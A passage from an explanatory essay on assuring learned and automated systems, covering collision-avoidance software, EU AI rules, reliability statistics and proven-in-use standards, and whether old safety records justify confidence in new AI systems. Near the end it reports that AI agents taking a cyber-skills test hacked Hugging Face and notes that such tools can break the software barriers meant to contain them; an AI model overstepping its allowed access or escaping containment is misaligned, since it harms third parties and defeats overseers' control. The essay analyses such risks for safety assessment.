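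TCAS's rules also contributed to the collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had detected that one crew was disobeying and told the other to climb. The rules did not allow that reversal, and engineers later changed them for this situation. Pilots' procedures now give TCAS priority over controllers, and controllers must stop directing an aircraft once they know it is responding to TCAS advice. ACAS X also assigns probabilities to different pilot responses, which should make it more robust, but only to behaviour its designers modelled.

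A system can also work as intended without preventing a collision. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. Katz and colleagues state that TCAS performed as designed. They see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters, which another version of ACAS X is meant to do.

### Where the law draws the line

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software mainly by their ability to infer outputs from inputs, for example through machine learning. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people. TCAS would probably fall outside this definition and the ACAS Xu networks inside it. The ACAS X table is harder to classify, because people chose the costs but a computer worked out the policy. These classifications have little practical effect, since the Act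 leaves most requirements for aircraft equipment to aviation law.

In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the definition of an AI system. They exclude some established optimisation methods and "classical heuristics", such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a formula, without learning from data. On that reading, Deep Blue would not count as an AI system, although its programmers could not predict its moves. A small neural network would count even if engineers had proved every property they wanted to check. The definition therefore doesn't separate predictable systems from unpredictable ones, though it may be sensible for other purposes, such as deciding who must document their training data.

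The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 uses a different test. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The requirement clearly covers a component that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that finished learning before the factory bought it.

### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

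In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield explains that aircraft autopilots don't learn because current methods of assurance assume that "the system being certified will never change". A system that learns changes its behaviour, so its certificate is no longer valid.

Winfield's point applies fully only to systems that learn in use. The ACAS Xu networks learned from the table, but their weights then stayed fixed, so a proof about them holds as long as those weights are used. Winfield also objects that nobody can understand a neural network's decisions by examining its internal structure. Reluplex, which appeared about a week after his article, partly answers this objection. It can prove that a network never gives certain advice, but it can't explain why.

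Aviation regulators make the same distinction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which stay the same in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only systems that finish training before they enter service. Outside aviation, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out how to build a safety case for a learned component in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They too concentrate on components trained in advance, though they think parts of the method could help with reinforcement learning.

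Freezing a system doesn't remove the problem if its makers keep replacing it. The Reluplex team planned to correct the violation of property 8 by retraining the network. The new network would have different weights, so the team would have to repeat any proofs about the old one. A company that regularly updates its driving software has the same difficulty, except that it usually has tests to repeat rather than proofs.

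Some guarantees survive further learning because they don't depend on the policy. If ACAS Xu went on learning in flight, it could still give only its five advisories, none with a turn rate above 3 degrees a second. But the proof that it never reports "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead would no longer hold after the first change to its weights. Similarly, a cap on what a pricing program may charge still protects customers after every update, but an engineer who inspected the program's table before an update may not know what it will charge afterwards.

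## Statistics: how much an old record says about a new kind of system

### One system that never changes

A safety record is easiest to interpret when nothing changes and the same machine goes on doing the same job in the same conditions. Suppose a lift's doors have closed n times without trapping anyone, and let p be the unknown chance that they trap somebody on any one use. If the uses are independent of each other, the chance of n clean uses in a row is

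(1 − p)^n.

The larger p is, the luckier the lift must have been. Statisticians often set the limit at the value of p for which such luck would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand such uses give a bound of 3 in 1,000, and a million give 3 in a million. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, the bound means that software with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance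 that the true rate is below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which might be zero.

The usual target for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this target is reasonable. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years with a system that only just meets it, the chance of at least one such failure is still about one in ten, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

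By the 3/n rule, we would need three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets the target. That is 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 342 years for a thousand of them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy of such a system to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. In practice, they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

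Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a Bayesian method, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. For an observer with no initial opinion, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. An observer who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 must have been nearly that confident before the test.

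Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only about 16 days of testing to meet their target, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years. But the tests have to resemble real use, and someone has to be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. An aircraft's flight controls receive at least ten inputs a second, so the exception doesn't cover them.

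### When the uses are not independent

The 3/n rule fails if a system's failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra number, λ, the chance that a failure on one use leads to a failure on the next. When λ = 1, the first use determines the outcome of all the others. If p is the chance of failure on any one use, the chance of n clean uses is then 1 − p for any n, so a million clean uses are no stronger evidence of reliability than one.

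Real systems are somewhere in between. Cars that share software, for example, also share its flaws, so their miles are not fully independent. Salako and Zhao applied their model to a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence could make an assessment extremely optimistic.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that a record with no failures sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few. This is because we would also expect a long run without failures from a system whose failures come in rare, large clusters. A few isolated failures would make that explanation less likely.

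Given these limits, Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear power guidelines at the time barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Under the 3/n rule, 30,000 failure-free tests are enough to support that figure, and a separate safety mechanism can provide the remaining protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also describes demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult.

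### Drawing from another barrel

All of this assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose you draw 300 balls from a barrel, putting each one back, and all of them are white. The 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of the balls in that barrel are black, but it gives no bound for another barrel.

This is Arbital's analogy for testing an AI while it is weak, and it applies equally to a new system that replaces an old one. In the analogy, draws from one barrel can still be evidence about the other if the two are similar. We also need a positive reason to think they differ, because general scepticism would rule out justified predictions too. Physicists are right to expect electrons to have the same mass next year, even though nobody can prove it.

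There is reason to expect learned systems to differ from hand-coded ones, since a wider range of options can turn a harmless objective into a harmful one, but this doesn't tell us how large the difference is. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether, and how closely, software that lands an aircraft automatically resembles software that carries out a pilot's commands throughout the flight. Engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity, either between programs or between the problems they solve.

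We have to choose which class of systems to take the safety record from. A learned trading program is a piece of business software, an automated trader, a product of reinforcement learning and, if it is good enough, a superhuman narrow system. Narrower classes contain systems more like the program, but fewer of them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects most of the leading accounts of probability, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Someone who holds that view must still decide which facts about the program to base their belief on.

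### The outside view

People take the outside view when they predict an outcome mainly from similar cases, not from the details of the case itself. For example, you might estimate how long your new kitchen will take by asking how long your neighbours' kitchens took. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this kind of approach to AI in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He wanted forecasters to use concepts that had already worked well on many past events, because a concept made for one new technology hasn't been tested in that way.

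The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They also expect people to keep control of AI by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access.

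The best case for the outside view rests on how well societies have dealt with new technology, and it doesn't require old machines to have been predictable. Steam boilers burst and early aircraft broke up in ways that nobody had foreseen. Engineers then investigated, insurers and regulators demanded changes, and accidents became rarer. If that is the relevant record, learned systems belong in the same class as earlier technologies, even though nobody can list their behaviour. Someone with this view would have roughly predicted both Waymo's low injury rate and its repeated recalls.

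People who think the class has changed should therefore say which part of that process would fail. The most likely candidate is learning from accidents. Engineers could learn from burst boilers because there were many of them and each one harmed only a few people. If the first serious failure of a new system harmed a whole society, engineers would have no smaller failures to learn from. Wiener had a similar fear, that we may understand a machine only after it has finished its task. This argument applies to systems that can do a lot of damage quickly, but hardly to most narrow systems.

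The outside view also offers less reassurance than the length of the record suggests. A billion uneventful lift rides are evidence about lifts. To predict whether the next *kind* of technology will cause a catastrophe, we have to count kinds. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for such cases, which they apply to methods of developing software. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and we had no initial opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

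(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose historians agree on 20 earlier kinds of automation, none of which caused a catastrophe. The formula gives the next kind a 21/22 chance, or about 95 per cent, of not causing one either, which leaves an alarming 5 per cent risk. A defender of the outside view can fairly reply that we have opinions about technology and should not start from ignorance. But then much of the reassurance comes from those opinions and not from the record.

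### A ceiling on confidence

We can allow for doubt about the reference class by treating it as a probability. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a new system shares whatever made the old one safe. If it doesn't, the old record is irrelevant, and we give the new system a 0.5 chance of being safe on other grounds. Let s be our confidence that the old system is safe. Our confidence in the new one is then

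0.6 × s + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6s + 0.2.

If s is 0.9, this comes to 0.74. Many more years of clean operation might raise s to 0.99, which gives 0.794. A longer record can't raise our confidence above 0.8, even if it makes us certain that the old system was safe, because watching the old system doesn't tell us whether the new one resembles it.

Evidence that the two systems are alike does raise the ceiling. If engineers showed that both had the same protective hardware, and this raised the 0.6 to 0.8, the ceiling would rise to 0.9.

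Testing the new system directly can help even more. Suppose we start with 0.8 confidence that the system is safe, a safe system never fails, and an unsafe one would fail once in every 100 uses on average. An unsafe system would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 uses without a failure, so 300 uses without a failure would raise our confidence to about 0.99. But if an unsafe system would fail only once in a million uses, the same test would leave our confidence at almost exactly 0.8. Catastrophic failures are presumably closer to this rare kind, which is why people want to rely on the old record.

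### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

The numbers in that example are invented, and real assessors have trouble justifying theirs. The full Bayesian method requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Hardly anyone has evidence detailed enough to support one. An assessor may be able to defend only a single statement, such as "we are 80 per cent sure that this system fails at most once in 10,000 uses".

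Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for such assessors. It considers every prior that agrees with what they have stated and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the assessor who made that statement wants to know how confident to be, after 200 clean uses, that the system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The worst prior looks like this:

- The 80 per cent sits at exactly 1 in 10,000. Systems in this group are then as likely as possible to have failed a test, so a clean record does them the least credit.
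- The other 20 per cent sits just above 1 in 1,000. These systems are unacceptable, but only just, so tests are least likely to expose them.

A system in the better group passes 200 tests with probability 0.9999^200, or about 0.98, and one in the worse group with probability 0.999^200, or about 0.82. The assessor's confidence should therefore be at least

(0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.82) ≈ 0.83.

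After 2,000 clean uses it would be about 0.96. Any other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least as much confidence.

The answer is cautious only about the question the assessor asked. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this caution as relative, because a different question about the same software can have a different worst prior. An assessor who reuses the prior from one question to answer another may be too optimistic.

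### Replacing an old system

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to using an old system's record to assess its replacement. They considered cases such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, where a new version takes over the same job in the same plant. Regulators often ask whether the new version is at least as good as the old one. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a medical device by a shorter route if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

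Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst case is an 11 per cent chance that the new system fails on its next demand. Most of this comes from the 10 per cent chance that the new system is worse, because the assessor's stated beliefs leave open that it could then fail every time. Tests of the new system without failures quickly lower the figure, as the middle column shows.

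| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand | The same, if the old system also has a 50 per cent chance of being free of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the chance never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor assumes that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 and that the new system is no worse, so both could fail exactly once in 1,000. This limit disappears in the last column because the assessor has a reason to think the old system might never fail.

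Littlewood and colleagues show that using an old system's record as the starting point for a new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, with some uncertainty, and the new system then passes 10,000 tests. Starting from the old record gives a failure chance of about 1 in 12,000, but the worst case is about 1 in 7,200. The tests rule out a terrible new system, but they are weaker evidence against one that is better than a terrible old system and still not good enough.

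An assessor needs a reason to believe that a new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an assessor could justify this belief when engineers have only fixed a bug or added safety checks around the old system, though even such changes can introduce new faults. Replacing hand-written rules with a learned program changes all of the decision-making at once, so the assessor has much less reason for the belief. They could be more confident if the old rules stayed in place to check the new program's commands.

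### Keeping the car and changing the season

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much new testing an old record can save. They imagine a self-driving car that has operated in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Bad conditions make up 14 per cent of the situations it meets in the colder months and 9 per cent in the warmer ones. The assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80 per cent sure, for each season, that it fails in at most one situation in 10,000. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car will fail in at most one situation in 1,000 in summer.

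The paper puts that confidence at 0.844 after 200 clean summer situations and no winter ones. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it only to about 0.899, and further winter driving adds less and less. In this example, 1,000 situations from the old record (winter) raise confidence as much as about 120 more from the new one (summer).

These figures look too high for a true worst case, and the paper leaves out its proof. With no winter driving to count, the problem reduces to the earlier example with the same numbers, which gave 0.83. With 1,000 clean winter situations, it is possible to construct a prior that fits all the stated beliefs and gives only about 0.85. This prior gives a 70 per cent chance that the car fails once in 10,000 situations in both seasons, and a 10 per cent chance to each of these possibilities:

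- It always fails in winter, but fails only once in 10,000 situations in summer.
- It never fails in winter, but fails slightly more than once in 1,000 situations in summer.
- It fails slightly more than once in 1,000 situations in both seasons.

If so, the guaranteed gain from the old record is about 0.02 at most, and not 0.055.

The paper also changes only the environment. The same car drives with the same software in both seasons, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Littlewood and colleagues had pointed out that the mathematics is the same whether one system moves between two environments or two systems take turns in one environment. But the assessor's beliefs would be very different. Weather records can support the claim that summer is easier than winter, but no such records exist to show that a neural network is no worse than the rules it replaced.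 If 1,000 uses of the same car count as only 120 in a milder season, it's hard to see how 1,000 uses of a different kind of machine could count as more.

### Proven in use

Safety standards already have rules about when an old record counts. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, let a developer argue that a component is "proven in use" instead of showing that it went through the full development process. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, summarise the conditions:

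- The program must be completely identical to the one with the record, down to the last bit, and must run on the same chip.
- The record must cover a long period, for example a year or more under IEC 61508.
- The record must meet numerical criteria, such as a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of operations.

Road vehicles have four safety levels, from A to D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the incident rate must be below 1,000 per billion hours at level A, 100 at level B, 10 at level C and 1 at level D. The level D limit is the same as the aviation target. By the 3/n rule, a component would need three billion hours without an incident to show that it meets level D. A million cars driven for 300 hours a year would take ten years to accumulate that many hours.

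Some standards call for less. Schäbe and Braband (2015) note in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience for its two highest safety levels, but doesn't explain where the figures come from. A million hours without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10^-6 per hour, which is 3,000 times weaker than the aviation target.

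Morikawa and Matsubara think developers could use the proven-in-use route, which relies on a component's operating record, for learned components. They consider it the cheapest and easiest of the five approaches they compare. Its big disadvantage is that nobody may retrain the component, since retraining changes the program and the record starts again from zero. A company that updates its driving software every few weeks would never qualify. A learned program also could not inherit the record of the hand-written program it replaced.

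The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 failures illustrate the need for such strict rules. Both happened after engineers trusted software that had worked on an earlier machine. Even if the software is identical, its safety record may not carry over when its surroundings change. Schäbe and Braband observe that developers need proven-in-use arguments when they want to move a product to a different environment, which is also when the old record is least reliable.

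### What the old record can't tell apart

A standard can simply refuse to count an old record, but someone deciding how much to worry about a new system may have little else to go on. They need to know why the old systems were safe. Two of the possible explanations are that engineers had listed what the machines would do, and that the machines had too little authority to cause a catastrophe. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change the odds between them:

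new odds = old odds × P(record | listing) / P(record | low authority).

The fraction is called a likelihood ratio. If listing kept us safe, the probability of seeing no catastrophe was perhaps 0.99. If low authority kept us safe, the probability was about the same. The ratio is then 1, and the odds don't change. Someone who began with even odds should still have even odds after a century of uneventful lifts.

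The record does count against some explanations. If luck alone had protected us, and it gave us a 10 per cent chance of getting this far, the record would favour each of the other two explanations, listing and low authority, over luck by about ten to one. But we can't use it to decide between those two.

To separate the effects of the two protections, we need systems that have one without the other. AlphaGo's harmless record is only weak evidence that powerful machines are safe without a listed policy. Nobody can list AlphaGo's policy, but even someone who thinks that listing is vital for powerful machines would not expect a Go program to hurt anybody. Systems with real authority whose policies nobody has listed or checked are more informative. There were very few of these until recently, and driverless taxis are among the first.

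A handful of such cases would settle the matter only slowly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system of this kind has a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm in its first ten years if listing matters, and a 2 per cent chance if it doesn't. One system that goes ten years without causing serious harm shifts the odds towards "listing doesn't matter" by a factor of 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Ten such systems, if they are independent, shift the odds by a factor of about 7.6. A single system that does cause serious harm shifts them the other way by a factor of ten, which more than cancels the ten successes.

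### Which protections a new system keeps

We don't always have to know which explanation is right. The old record applies to a new system that keeps every protection the old ones had, whichever of them mattered, and is nearly useless as evidence about a system that keeps none. Most superhuman narrow systems keep some of the protections, and the table compares three kinds of system. The protein-structure predictor is a program like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. The trading system is a learned program that buys and sells by itself. The cyber tool looks for weaknesses in computer systems and breaks into them, and companies pay for it so that they can find those weaknesses before criminals do.

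| Protection | Protein-structure predictor | Trading system | Cyber tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody listed or checked the policy | No | No | No |
| The outputs do little by themselves | Yes: it only describes a shape | No: its orders spend money | No: its commands run on real computers |
| A barrier works independently of the program | Hardly needed | Possible: a cap on orders, or a halt by the exchange | Weak: most such barriers are software, which the tool is good at breaking |
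| People can step in | Yes: scientists decide what to do with each prediction | Partly: staff can disconnect it if they notice in time | Partly: staff may not know which computers it has reached |
| Events are slow enough to correct | Yes: laboratory work takes weeks or months | No: it can lose millions in a minute | No: one command can do lasting damage |

None of the three systems keeps the first protection. If that protection alone explained the past safety record, the record would be equally weak evidence about all three. But the predictor keeps the other protections, so the record of ordinary scientific software, which also only displays results, is quite good evidence about its risk of accidents. Decades of uneventful software use provide little evidence about how likely someone is to use the predictions to help design a toxin.

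The trading system's protections depend on its owner. A firm can restore one of the protections that old automation had by connecting a position limit to the software that sends the orders, which Knight Capital failed to do, and putting the limit where the trading program can't change it. But the limit covers only the firm's own losses. Several learned traders reacting to each other may still harm other people in the market while each stays within its limit. The German petrol stations' pricing software seems to have caused harm through similar reactions.

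Even the protections that seem available for the cyber tool may not work. A company can run it in an isolated part of a network, but software enforces that isolation, and the tool is designed to break through software. OpenAI's general-purpose agents were taking a test of these skills when they hacked Hugging Face. The good safety record of older automation includes very few programs that were better than their makers at defeating the barriers around them.

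In the formula for the ceiling, the 0.6 can stand for the chance that the old record was due to protections the new system still has. That chance might reasonably be 0.9 for the predictor, 0.4 for a trading system with a good limit and 0.1 for the cyber tool. If we again give each a 0.5 chance of being safe on other grounds, the ceilings are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55, so the old record adds at most 0.05 to the cyber tool's original 0.5. The exact values are guesses, but they show that one old record can justify very different amounts of confidence in systems that are all narrow, superhuman and impossible to predict move by move.
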